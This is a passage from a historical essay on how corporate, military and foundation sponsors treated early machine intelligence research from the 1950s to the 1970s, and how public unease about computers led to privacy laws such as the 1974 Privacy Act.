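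There is a stronger case that management ended the geometry project and the brain simulations, since nobody at IBM seems to have continued either one for long. Rochester's absence may have made them vulnerable. He had started the work but spent the 1958–59 academic year as a visiting professor at MIT, so he was away for part of the period when the company turned against it.

### Other reasons to stop

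The stockholders' complaint was reasonable on its own terms. Bernstein's program took eight minutes a move, so it needed 5 hours and 20 minutes to make 40 moves. At the $300 an hour that IBM had charged for its Manhattan calculator in 1950, the computer time for one game would have cost $1,600. The official argument that the program would impress businessmen depended on its playing well, but it played like a beginner.

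The geometry program was a greater scientific achievement, but IBM had no obvious customers for it. A bank that needed to process checks had no use for a machine that could prove two triangles equal. IBM was selling ordinary business computers as fast as it could build them, and engineers who worked on theorems could not work on products that customers had already ordered. A manager could have ended Gelernter's project for these reasons without having heard that any customers were frightened.

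Ralph Gomory, who had joined IBM's research staff in 1959 and become the company's senior vice president for science, gave a similar explanation when he met McCorduck at a party in April 1983. She had just published a book that criticized IBM for its aversion to artificial intelligence. He told her that the company had no such bias, but that until a few years earlier it had not seen much potential in symbolic reasoning programs, which work with statements and rules, as Gelernter's did. He said it had done excellent work on robotics and speech recognition.

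Gomory had a reputation to defend, and he wasn't senior enough in 1959 to have made the decision. But McCorduck later concluded that he was right and that IBM had taken artificial intelligence very seriously, despite years of advertising to the contrary. Some of his colleagues had honest scientific doubts. At the same party, Alan Hoffman, an IBM mathematician, told her that expert systems, a popular kind of reasoning program, had achieved very little.

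IBM also neglected time-sharing, a new idea that frightened nobody. Time-sharing lets many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. McCarthy wanted it so that researchers could watch their programs run and improve them on the spot. But Gene Amdahl, who led the design of IBM's next big computer, the 360, decided that the machine didn't need special equipment for time-sharing. MIT's researchers wanted that equipment badly enough to negotiate with General Electric instead. McCarthy recalled that Watson then told his staff to give MIT anything it wanted, but MIT had already chosen General Electric.

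The time-sharing episode is a useful comparison because it involved the same company and many of the same researchers, but fear played no part. IBM's managers passed over time-sharing, though professors loved it, until they risked losing an important customer, and no customer was threatening to leave over research on geometry proofs.

IBM returned to chess when it had a better chance of winning. In the late 1980s, machines built at Carnegie Mellon University defeated two grandmasters, and a victory over the world champion began to seem possible. The recognition such a win would bring attracted IBM, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, and in late 1989 the company began the project that produced Deep Blue. IBM apparently wanted the public to be amazed by a machine that could beat the best human player, and Bernstein's program could not have brought it that publicity in 1958.

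Fear of losing customers very probably influenced what IBM's salesmen said about computers, as McCorduck, McCarthy and Yood's archival work all suggest. It is only plausible that the same fear helped end the research. IBM's managers knew about the public's anxiety and the dates roughly fit, but no known record from the time gives fear as the reason, and poor commercial prospects would explain the decision almost as well.

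### What the field lost

At first McCarthy thought IBM would be a leader in the field. In a later history of his work, which the National Research Council quotes, he recalled that IBM had looked like "a good bet to pursue artificial intelligence research vigorously". The company had its own computers, which universities usually had to beg for, and employed people who knew them thoroughly.

Some of the most important work was already leaving IBM before 1959. At IBM in the summer of 1958, McCarthy tried to write a program for differentiation, the calculus operation that finds a rate of change. To differentiate a sum such as x² + 3x, a program must differentiate x² and 3x separately and add the results. The natural way to write this is recursion, in which a program uses itself on each part. IBM's programming language, Fortran, did not allow recursion. McCarthy went back to MIT that fall and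 began developing a new language, Lisp, which became one of the main tools of artificial intelligence research.

IBM nevertheless helped McCarthy. Rochester contributed to Lisp during his year at MIT, and McCarthy's first memo on the language survives only because Rochester saved it. The company also let MIT use the 704 for free, so it was supplying equipment for artificial intelligence research there at about the time it was losing interest in doing such research itself.

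Other groups were ready to continue the research. MIT had an artificial intelligence project by 1958, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were working at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and McCarthy started another group at Stanford in the 1960s. After 1962 these groups had far more money, most of it from the Defense Department. The methods IBM's researchers had explored survived because the researchers had published them and because McCarthy and Minsky already knew the work.

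The losses were probably greater among individuals and in industry. Gelernter and Bernstein left the field, and Rochester largely stopped working in it. IBM was also so dominant that other manufacturers watched what it did. When McCorduck visited Hitachi in 1982, she learned that the company saw itself as a follower of IBM and would willingly take up artificial intelligence only when IBM thought it worth doing. Hitachi's view in 1982 is weak evidence about 1959, but it suggests how one company's lack of interest could have discouraged others.

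IBM's boasting may have harmed checkers research more than any fear of its machines did. In 1966 Samuel's program played the world champion, Walter Hellman, and the English champion, Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight games. IBM did not publicize the defeats. According to the University of Alberta's account, Samuel's work had left the false impression that checkers was a solved game, so researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years.

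## Government money for machine intelligence, 1954–1973

When IBM lost interest in artificial intelligence, researchers still had a richer sponsor in the US armed forces, which had begun paying for such work in the 1950s. Some of the people who wanted government money freely used the idea of the electronic brain to get it. One of their best-known efforts took place at IBM's headquarters.

### The translating "brain"

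On January 7, 1954, in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English a few seconds later. Leon Dostert, a Georgetown University linguist who had organized the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, had taken the idea to his friend Thomas Watson of IBM. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert's main aim was probably to attract money for more research.

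IBM announced that the machine had translated more than sixty sentences. Paul Garvin, the linguist who worked out the rules, later listed 49, and reporters wrote down only 12. Most were statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes."

The program had a dictionary of 250 words and word endings, and six rules that relied on number tags. The Russian for "major general," for example, is *gyeneral mayor*. Garvin tagged *gyeneral* 21 and *mayor* 110. Whenever the program reached a word tagged 110, it checked for an earlier word tagged 21 and, if it found one, printed the two in reverse order.

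The computer used other tags to choose between meanings. It could translate the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on the tag of the word before it. Garvin gave the name Vladimir the tag for "appears", so the computer correctly printed "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning." But the same verb is used to say that someone is a director, and the tag would have produced nonsense in that kind of sentence. Hutchins concludes that the dictionary entries for the sentences outside chemistry suited only this demonstration. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative.

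IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, called the 701 a "brain" more than a dozen times. It also made the obedient-machine argument that the brain "cannot think independently" and only carries out detailed human instructions. IBM was happy to advertise a brain when it wanted attention, a few years before its salesmen were calling computers morons. Dostert predicted that computers would be translating important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three. He thought that scientific literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

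The story made front pages across the country. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, wrote in The New York Times that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Other headlines included "Robot brain translates Russian into King's English" and "Polyglot brainchild". None of the headlines that Hutchins quotes mentions a harm, not even the obvious one that translators might lose work.

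### Who paid for translation, and why

Georgetown's first grant in the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, a list of grants up to 1965, is dated June 29, 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration made headlines. Hutchins, however, writes that CIA money for Georgetown was the immediate result of the demonstration. The grant was for $100,000, of which the CIA supplied $65,000 and the National Science Foundation the rest. Dostert (1957) recalled in *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* that before the grant his group had continued only "on a very limited scale". A rival group at MIT had received $18,700 from the foundation in October 1954.

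*Machine Translation* (Borel, 1960), a CIA statement prepared for a House committee, explains part of the delay. Early in 1955 the agency asked the Defense Department about one of Dostert's proposals. The department's representatives would not authorize any money, but said they would be very interested "once its feasibility has been firmly established". A year after the front-page stories, they still doubted that the idea would work, and that doubt, not fear, was their recorded reason for refusing.

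The CIA had been interested in machine translation since 1951, so the demonstration can't have created that interest. The agency wanted Soviet scientific literature in English soon after publication. By 1960 Americans were translating about 53 million words of it a year, nearly all for the government, and the CIA expected Russian publications to outgrow what competent translators could handle.

Soviet competition helped too. Soviet scientists had studied reports of the New York experiment, and in 1956 they announced that their BESM computer had translated English into Russian. Dostert thought the announcement was "not unrelated" to the renewal of American support. His demonstration may therefore have won him some of his funding indirectly, by encouraging the Soviet work. The Soviet announcement can't explain all of the funding, since the CIA had approached the National Science Foundation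 the year before.

By 1965 the government had spent about $19.8 million on machine translation research, including $11.9 million from the Defense Department. Georgetown had received about $1.7 million.

### The Navy's perceptron

The Navy went further than IBM by promising a machine that would teach itself. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had designed the perceptron as a simplified model of the brain. Its sensors send signals through a layer of connecting units to an output, and training changes the strength of the connections.

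A simplified version with two light sensors shows the principle. Each sensor has a weight, which starts at 0. The machine adds up the weights of the sensors that are lit and answers "left" if the total is above 0 and "right" otherwise. With a light on the left, the total is 0 and the machine wrongly answers "right", so the learning rule adds 1 to the left sensor's weight. The next time the light is on the left, the total is 1 and the machine answers "left". A light on the right still gives a total of 0 and the correct answer, "right". The rule sets the weights using correct answers that a person has to supply.

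In July 1958, the Navy showed reporters a simulation of the perceptron on an IBM 704, because the machine itself didn't exist yet. The simulation learned to distinguish left from right after about fifty tries. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished device to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

Reporters could take their large claims directly from the Navy and Rosenblatt. In the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), Navy staff told government agencies and contractors that Rosenblatt had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a machine that could recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control", and that the pilot model was about a year from completion. Rosenblatt (1958) mentioned science fiction in his laboratory's magazine and wrote that people were "about to witness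 the birth of such a machine".

The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. A Tulsa newspaper ran "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) complained that such headlines were "hardly designed to inspire scientific confidence". In his account, they embarrassed other scientists rather than frightening them. He listed the press coverage as one of three main reasons for those scientists' hostility, along with the lack of mathematical rigor in his early reports and a misunderstanding of his purpose, which was to explain natural intelligence, not to build an artificial one. He thought the misunderstanding might have mattered most.

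The Navy had been supporting the project in Buffalo since July 1957, a year before the publicity, and continued to do so after the Frankenstein headline. In September 1959 it began supporting a second group, at Cornell University in Ithaca. The Air Force's Rome Air Development Center helped with the machine, and the Atomic Energy Commission provided computer time.

### Half a grant for Dartmouth

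The Rockefeller Foundation is a better candidate for a nervous sponsor, because it gave McCarthy and the other founders of artificial intelligence only about half of what they wanted for their 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth. They had said openly that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to Hertog (2026) in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, they requested $14,000 and received $7,500 from a foundation that "didn't think much of the proposal".

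The National Research Council reports that the two foundation officers involved, Warren Weaver and Robert Morison, were "initially skeptical", but doesn't say why. Their actions suggest that they doubted the science rather than feared its aim. Morison pressed the organizers to invite a wider range of participants, as someone trying to improve the meeting would. The foundation also paid for half of it, which it would have had little reason to do if the officers had thought the aim was dangerous.

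Weaver was an unlikely person to be uneasy about machines doing mental work. He had suggested using computers for translation in 1947, and his 1949 memorandum started machine translation research in the United States. The Rockefeller Foundation also paid for the first conference on machine translation in 1952, according to the US House of Representatives (1960).

### Armer's complaint

Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, who had visited Soviet computer laboratories in 1959, made the best contemporary case that hostility to machine intelligence held research back. In "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", an essay from the early 1960s, he argued that negative attitudes "tend to inhibit such research".

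Armer put some of the blame on his own profession. He admitted that when newspapers began writing about giant brains, the people who built computers had rushed to deny that the machines could think. If he was right, these denials had also made it harder to defend research on machines that might do more. He also complained that manufacturers exaggerated what their products could do. A sponsor could therefore have heard from some people in the industry that machines would never think, and from others that they could already do almost anything.

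He also cited a letter whose writer preferred to call an intelligent machine a "problem solver". The objection was to the name, so a sponsor who disliked talk of thinking could still fund the same theorem-proving program as problem solving. Newell and Simon had already called their subject "complex information processing" when they reported on it at Dartmouth.

To prove his point, Armer would have needed a case in which an agency rejected a proposal because the idea of a thinking machine disturbed its officials. No such case has come to light. The National Research Council's historians similarly claim that controversy over the field's social, ethical and philosophical implications affected its funding, but they cite no grant refused for those reasons in their account of the 1950s and early 1960s.

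The work at RAND, Armer's employer, is evidence against a general reluctance to fund machine intelligence. Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist there, a program that proved theorems in logic and that many regard as the first successful artificial intelligence program. The Air Force had paid for almost all of it, including the computer.

Still, attitudes can inhibit research even when no one refuses a proposal. A young mathematician may choose a more respectable subject, or a department head may discourage a proposal before anyone writes it. Armer was in a good position to hear about such cases, so his claim deserves some weight. But a scientist who avoided the field because his colleagues thought it foolish was responding to ridicule, not to fear of what the machines might do.

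Armer cited Soviet competition when he asked for a better climate for research. Borel made a similar argument to Congress, saying that the Soviet translation program "considerably exceeds our own in scope and size". Both men evidently expected fear of Soviet machines to be more persuasive than any unease about American ones.

### ARPA's money

In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department, opened an office for computing research. Until then, university research on artificial intelligence had been small in scale. McCarthy and Minsky started their MIT project in the late 1950s by asking the head of a military-funded laboratory for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch. In return they agreed to supervise some of his graduate students.

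Project MAC, ARPA's time-sharing project at MIT, had an annual budget of $2.3 million and spent roughly a third of it on artificial intelligence, with few specific objectives. That was about $770,000 a year, or about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. ARPA also supported Carnegie, and Stanford after McCarthy moved there. From 1966 the Stanford Research Institute had a center that built a robot called Shakey. Newell later said that nothing like ARPA's effort "had been in our wildest imaginings". Research money grew for more than a decade after the Dartmouth workshop, contrary to Hertog's claim that it dried up when the workshop failed to deliver a thinking machine.

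Garvey (2018) argues in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that researchers' bold predictions attracted this money. In 1957 Simon and Newell told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied that such statements were magnificent but "not scientific writing". Garvey thinks the predictions drew ARPA's attention.

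They may have helped, but ARPA didn't open its computing office until five years later, and its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, gave another reason. He considered artificial intelligence a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which help officers follow events and direct their forces. The official reason for supporting learning machines was therefore their use in military command, where Wiener thought they were most dangerous.

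Garvey also thinks the same predictions added to the fear that computers would take people's jobs. The early 1960s are therefore a useful test of whether that fear could restrain spending on machine intelligence. ARPA opened its office the year Kennedy called automation the country's major domestic challenge, and it was expanding its program when the Triple Revolution committee warned Johnson about "cybernation". The federal government paid to retrain displaced workers but also, through a different department, paid for research on more capable machines.

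### Why sponsors cut back

Machine translation lost its support first. In 1964 its sponsors set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge what they were getting for their money. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, ALPAC's 1966 report found that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. The report also found no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, may already have been losing patience. It had cut its spending from $2,045,000 in 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, though the amount had always varied widely from year to year.

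The 1954 demonstration was designed to attract money, and its publicity contributed directly to ALPAC's verdict. The committee compared the output of newer Georgetown programs with sentences from the 1954 system, such as "TNT is produced from coal." Unlike the old sentences, the new ones needed correction, so the field seemed to have gone backward. Hutchins points out that the comparison was unfair, because Garvin had tailored the first system to a small range of sentences, whereas the later programs had to deal with ordinary scientific texts. Hutchins also thinks that government agencies had accepted the early predictions far too uncritically.

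The perceptron's difficulties were partly mathematical. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert emphasized what such machines could not do. A standard example is answering "yes" when exactly one of two lights is on. Suppose a machine's two light sensors connect directly to the output with weights *a* and *b*, and the machine answers "yes" when the weights of the sensors that detect light add up to more than a threshold *t*.

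- With no lights on, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so *t* can't be less than 0.
- With one light on, the answer should be "yes", so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*.
- With both on, the answer should be "no", so *a* + *b* must not be greater than *t*.

But if *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. No choice of weights will work, however long the training lasts. Extra layers of adjustable connections can solve the problem, but researchers in the 1960s had no good way to train them. Money for this kind of research was scarce throughout the 1970s.

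ARPA's generous funding ended for a more political reason. In the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose. The rule covered every science the department supported, so it can't have been a reaction to thinking machines in particular. It led ARPA to favor projects such as autonomous tanks and battle management. This pushed artificial intelligence closer to weapons, which legislators who feared machines in control would hardly have wanted.

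Some programs also disappointed ARPA. It had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced one that recognized speech only if the words came in a particular order. ARPA's managers felt the researchers had duped them, and in 1974 they canceled a contract worth $3 million a year.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later blamed his colleagues for the cuts. In an interview that Garvey quotes, he said they had promised ARPA too much, delivered less, and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more." He had heard that ARPA's staff wanted to teach some of them a lesson by cutting their two-million-dollar contracts to almost nothing. His account is secondhand and was given much later, but it agrees with what happened to the speech project. Newspapers may also have raised ARPA's expectations,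 but the promises Moravec described were in the researchers' own grant proposals, and the agency's managers could hold them to those.

In Britain, the mathematician Sir James Lighthill reviewed the field in an official 1973 report and concluded that it had failed to achieve its "grandiose objectives". His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. With ten choices at each of twenty steps, a program has 10<sup>20</sup> possible paths, and a computer checking a million paths a second would need about three million years to search them all. McCarthy replied that researchers had recognized this problem from the beginning.

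McCarthy and two British colleagues debated Lighthill that year in a BBC program called "The general purpose robot is a mirage". As the title suggests, Lighthill's official criticism was that the machines didn't work, whereas British journalists in the late 1940s had warned of a "monster in control". Wikipedia describes the result as the "complete dismantling" of British research in the field, but also reports that work continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex.

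The American cuts may also have done less damage than researchers remembered. The historian Thomas Haigh, whom Wikipedia quotes, found that the main American professional group for artificial intelligence had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what people usually call the worst years, it had 3,500.

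## Public opinion and the first computer laws, 1963–1974

In May 1963, interviewers asked a cross-section of 3,000 Americans what they thought of computers. Headline writers, salesmen and politicians had been guessing at the answer. Robert Lee, a sociologist who consulted for IBM, described the results in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966 and in an academic journal paper in 1970. IBM very probably paid for the survey. The magazine article doesn't name a sponsor, but in it Lee refers to "we in the computer industry".

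### Two attitudes in one person

The interviewers read out statements and recorded how much people agreed with each. *A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges* (Agnir, 1989) reprinted 17 of them. Some were about usefulness, such as whether computers sped up scientific progress or were "very important to our man-in-space program". Others resembled the headlines of 1946, including "Electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening."

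Lee found that most people saw the computer as a useful tool. But he also found a "secondary undercurrent of uneasiness" associated with the belief that the computer was an independent thinking machine. According to Martin, people who held this awesome-thinking-machine view agreed that computers could think like a human being, that there was no limit to what they could do, and that they staggered the imagination.

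The two attitudes were independent, so Lee could infer almost nothing about one from the other. Suppose 70 out of 100 people think computers are useful and 30 find them unsettling. If the attitudes are independent, about 21 people hold both, because 70 percent of the 30 who are unsettled also think computers are useful, whereas nobody would hold both if the attitudes were opposites. A pollster who asked only whether people were for or against computers would probably count those 21 as supporters and never learn that they were uneasy.

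This helps explain how companies could buy thousands of computers while novelists and filmmakers were frightening people with them. It also suggests that advertisements about usefulness would have done little to calm anyone, since many uneasy people already agreed that computers were useful. IBM's salesmen had a better approach when they told customers that the computer was only a quick moron, because they were disputing the belief that went with the unease.

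Lee reported that automation and the loss of jobs worried people less than the thought of a machine that could do what only human minds had done, which made them feel inferior. Turing had described this fear in 1950 and suspected that intellectuals felt it most, but Lee found it in a cross-section of the public.

Lee's finding about jobs deserves some caution. As a consultant to IBM, he had reason to welcome it, and a clerk can worry about her job without finding computers uncanny. In the issue of Datamation that carried Lee's article, advertisers promoted a reading machine that they said never phoned in sick and could replace "all-or almost all" of a company's keypunch operators.

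Lee thought public misunderstandings caused the unease, and admitted that the industry's enthusiasm might have encouraged those misunderstandings. Many people believed that a computer could solve any problem and was always right. Few understood how much work programmers did. College-educated people who knew something about data processing through their jobs or friends were less uneasy than similar people who didn't, and those who worked directly with computers were hardly uneasy at all. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had noticed the same calm in about 60 users of MIT's time-sharing system.

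Familiarity may well reduce fear, but people who dislike computers are also less likely to take jobs that involve them, which would produce the same pattern. Lee doubted that the results would hold once millions of nontechnical people were exchanging messages with programs that could adapt to them.

### Later surveys

In 1971 Time magazine and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella group for computing associations, sponsored another national survey. A report in the magazine Computer, *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), almost certainly describes it. As the title indicates, people were both hopeful and worried about computers, as they had been in Lee's interviews eight years earlier.

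Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer enthusiasts, later published a survey in which 80 percent of adults and 57 percent of young people thought computers were best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks. The adults also expected computers to replace low-skill jobs but to create as many jobs as they eliminated. Most of these adults evidently thought of a computer more as a machine for routine work than as a brain, though the magazine may have reached unusually well-informed people.

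In a survey for the Government of Canada (1972), 70 percent of respondents thought that computers would cause unemployment or could make serious errors by ignoring human factors, while 47 percent expected them to raise the standard of living. At least 17 percent must therefore have held both the hope and one of the worries. Respondents were less convinced that computers could form concepts or make decisions. Canadians around 1971 seem to have been more concerned about jobs and mistakes than about machines that thought, which differs from what Lee had found in the United States.

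P. R. Morrison gave Lee's questions to students at the University of New England in Australia in 1981 and published a comparison two years later. He reported much concern about unemployment, dehumanization and the control computers might have over people's lives. According to Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, Morrison found that negative attitudes explained the largest share of the variance in the answers, whereas in Lee's survey the useful-tool view had explained the most.

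Variance measures how much people's answers differ. If 100 people agree equally strongly that computers are useful, their answers have no variance. Morrison's result therefore means that his students disagreed more about the dangers of computers than about the benefits, not that most of them were afraid. They were all students at a single Australian university, so nobody can tell whether they differed from Lee's Americans because opinion had changed in 18 years or because of their age, education or country.

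Noble and O'Connor's own survey, at the same university's library in 1984, is more useful for distinguishing awe from fear. It collected 271 usable sets of answers about computers in general and the library's new computer catalog. Distrust of computers varied widely, yet 95.6 percent of the respondents accepted the catalog. At least among these library users, amazement at computers went more closely with approval than with distrust. This was true both of the statement that computers "stagger your imagination" and of the statement that there was no limit to what they could do, which had both belonged to the awesome-thinking-machine view in Lee's survey.

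People's answers in an interview may also be a poor predictor of what they do. Agnir describes a study in which B. Offir interviewed physiology teachers at the University of London and found them very favorable to computers in teaching. He then had programs written for their courses and offered them the programs and the machines, but none of the teachers used them.

No survey from 1963 or later can show what people believed between 1946 and 1962. If 40 percent of Americans had called electronic brains frightening in 1963, that figure could have risen from 10 percent in 1946 or fallen from 80 percent. Comparing older and younger respondents wouldn't resolve this, since people may become warier of new machines as they age. The press, scientists and novelists left plenty of evidence of their own views from those years, but the public's opinion is mostly unknown.

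### The National Data Center

Fear about the records that computers kept finally led to laws. In 1965 a committee of economists under Richard Ruggles of Yale University recommended a federal center to preserve the government's statistics and make them available for research. Agencies kept their figures in different forms, often on cards or tapes that outsiders couldn't easily use. The Bureau of the Budget asked another economist, Edgar Dunn, to review the plan, and he supported it.

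The economists wanted averages and totals, but they often needed records of individual people to calculate them. Suppose the Labor Department knows which 500 people in a city took a retraining course, and the Social Security Administration knows what everyone in the city earns. If average earnings in the city rise by $200, nobody can tell whether the course helped. A researcher has to find each of the 500 people in the earnings file by name or Social Security number before comparing them with similar people who didn't take the course and discarding the names.

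Lance Hoffman (1969) reviewed the arguments about linking records in a computing journal and wrote that working around incompatible records already placed "severe strains" on the rules against disclosing information about individuals. A supporter of the center could therefore argue that one well-guarded collection would protect people better than improvised exchanges.

But matching records to compute an average also creates a file on each person. An official who could connect training records with earnings could also connect either with tax returns, military service or an arrest, and might forget to remove the names. Dunn distinguished a statistical system, which reports on groups, from an intelligence system, which reports on individuals. The distinction was sound, but it depended on how people used the center, since the same tapes could serve both purposes. The economists wrote little in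 their early proposals about how to prevent misuse.

### The hearings of 1966

Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey held three days of hearings titled "The Computer and Invasion of Privacy" in July 1966. His House subcommittee had spent the previous year on lie detectors and on personality tests for federal employees. Gallagher warned of a "Computerized Man" who would lose his individuality and privacy, his talents and earning capacity reduced to a reel of tape. Vance Packard, who had written a popular book on surveillance, thought that Big Brother might turn out to be a bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency rather than a man greedy for power.

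Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, raised a more technical difficulty. Organizations were beginning to connect their computers by telephone line, so they might create the equivalent of a national data bank even if Congress never paid for a central one.

The blog post *the computer and invasion of privacy 7* (2020) reprints a July 28 statement by Burton Squires, who called the old argument that machines only do what they are told "essentially true" but "practically false". He said it overlooked speed. A car is about 15 times as fast as a person on foot, while a computer was about a million times as fast as pencil and paper. Like Turing and Wiener, he added that a program could modify itself until even its programmer couldn't predict what it would do next.

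But this did not alarm Squires, who insisted that a computer was "a machine, not an animate being" and performed no better than its engineers and programmers. At the end, he objected to the data center because it could give the executive branch immediate summaries of everyone's business and personal lives, and he doubted that this could happen without violating people's rights. His objection didn't depend on artificial intelligence, since a simple program that did exactly what its owners wanted could have caused that harm.

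In August 1968 the parent committee of Gallagher's subcommittee recommended that no work on the center go ahead until its planners had fully explored how to protect privacy and had guaranteed it as far as possible. Congress never funded the center. The effect of fear is much better documented here than in IBM's laboratories, because the legislators gave their reason publicly before the decision was made.

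Fear may not have been the only obstacle to the data center, since agencies that had promised people confidentiality were reluctant to hand over their records. The center's defeat did not stop the government from building data banks. In January 1967, six months after the hearings, the FBI opened its National Crime Information Center, a computer system that let police forces across the country look up wanted people and stolen property. It had a narrower purpose than the data center, and the police supported it.

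### From one project to general laws

The West German state of Hesse passed the first law on computerized personal records in October 1970. There, too, concern centered on a particular project, the state government's centralization of its data processing. The law created an independent commissioner to receive citizens' complaints and monitor whether computers were shifting power between the branches of government. The monitoring role was as close as any of these early laws came to addressing the fear of losing control to machines, but it reflected a concern that officials might gain power over the legislature.

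In Sweden, protests over the 1970 census drew attention to computerized records. Swedish law had long given the public access to most government documents, but now a company could copy a whole register onto tape and store it in a private data bank. Some also worried that a hostile power might use a computer to find military specialists who could be open to a bribe because they had recently retired, were divorced and owed heavy maintenance payments. Such a list could be compiled even if no single record was secret. In 1973, parliament passed the Data Act, the first national law of its kind.

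American senators meanwhile had a real case of misuse to investigate. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, revealed that the Army was watching civilian political activity across the country and keeping files on it, some on computers. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina held hearings on federal data banks the next year. In May 1971 Computers and Automation, the magazine that Edmund Berkeley had founded, printed an article by Jerome Wiesner, the president-elect of MIT, on how an "information tyranny" could develop without updated legal safeguards for privacy. Wiesner was asking for control of files, whereas Berkeley had asked in 1949 for public control of machines that could think and act.

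The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare gave legislators something they could enact. Its advisory committee, under Willis Ware of RAND, who had warned about computer security in 1967, published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* in July 1973. The committee proposed a code of fair information practice with five rules:

- No organization may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
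- People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organization uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organization from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- Any organization that keeps such records must make sure they are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

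People can apply these rules without knowing how the computer works or whether it thinks. If a clerk enters one man's arrest under another man's number, the second man can ask to see his record, point out the mistake and have it corrected. A judge can decide whether the agency refused him.

Congress included much of the code in the Privacy Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on December 31, 1974. The three laws differed in how much they covered and who enforced them.

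| Law | What it covered | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse, 1970 | Computerized records of state and local authorities | An independent commissioner took complaints and reported to the legislature |
| Sweden, 1973 | Computerized registers of people, both public and private | A Data Inspection Board licensed registers, although those that parliament or the government had ordered needed no license |
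| United States, 1974 | Federal records that agencies looked up by a person's name or number, on paper or computer | People could see their records, ask for corrections and sue the agency |

The American law was the weakest of the three as a law about computers, because it treated card files and magnetic tapes alike and did not cover private companies. Ervin had wanted a permanent privacy board, but Congress created only a temporary commission to study the subject. Ware's committee had also decided against a licensing agency, partly because it doubted that the public would support one large enough to regulate every system.

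### Whether the brain image mattered

Members of Congress knew the image of the thinking machine. In the winter before Gallagher's hearings, the psychologist Miller (1966) complained in *Thinking machines* of an "enormous outpouring" of writing on minds and machines. Squires then raised the subject before the subcommittee. But Congress gave a different reason for passing the Privacy Act, declaring that computers had "greatly magnified the harm to individual privacy" that could come from personal records. It also called computers essential to efficient government.

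At earlier hearings in 1965, Gallagher's subcommittee had used much the same arguments about privacy and dignity against lie detectors and personality tests, which nobody called electronic brains. The Army's surveillance and the Watergate scandal also had much to do with the act's passage in 1974, and many of the worst abuses involved no computer. The men who broke into the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist in 1971, for example, were looking for a paper file they could use to discredit him. Fear of data banks thus had its own sources in surveillance and the growth of record keeping. The Computer History Museum's *A reflection on life with computers* traces some of the unease to the late 1950s, when people began to wonder whether organizations cared more about their data than about them.

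The brain image may still have helped in a small way, though this influence is undocumented. If many people thought a computer was always right, as Lee found, they had reason to fear that nobody would believe them when it was wrong. Gallagher's "Computerized Man" also appealed to a worry about human standing that Lee had found in his interviews. By the early 1970s, people had a simpler reason to want their files corrected, because many had received a mistaken computer bill and struggled to get it fixed.

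The surveys also give some evidence that people viewed computer records differently from computer judgments. In a study that Agnir summarizes, Kenneth Kerber found that people were somewhat favorable to computerized files on individuals but moderately unfavorable to letting computers make decisions about those individuals. In the Creative Computing survey, 61 percent of adults thought engineers could design a computer system that protected the privacy of data, and 26 percent thought they couldn't.

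### Why this fear produced laws

Gallagher could oppose a specific agency's proposal, which Congress could stop by refusing to fund it. People who feared thinking machines had no similar proposal to oppose in the 1960s. ARPA was funding artificial intelligence research, but no agency had asked Congress for permission to build a machine that might take control, and the researchers' programs still handled geometry and Russian grammar poorly.

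The harms from records were also easy to identify. A citizen could lose a job because of a mistaken entry, or find that soldiers had recorded which meetings she attended. The person harmed could testify, and lawmakers could identify the official responsible and the budget involved. The machine Wiener described, which would pursue the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop it, had so far harmed people only in fiction.

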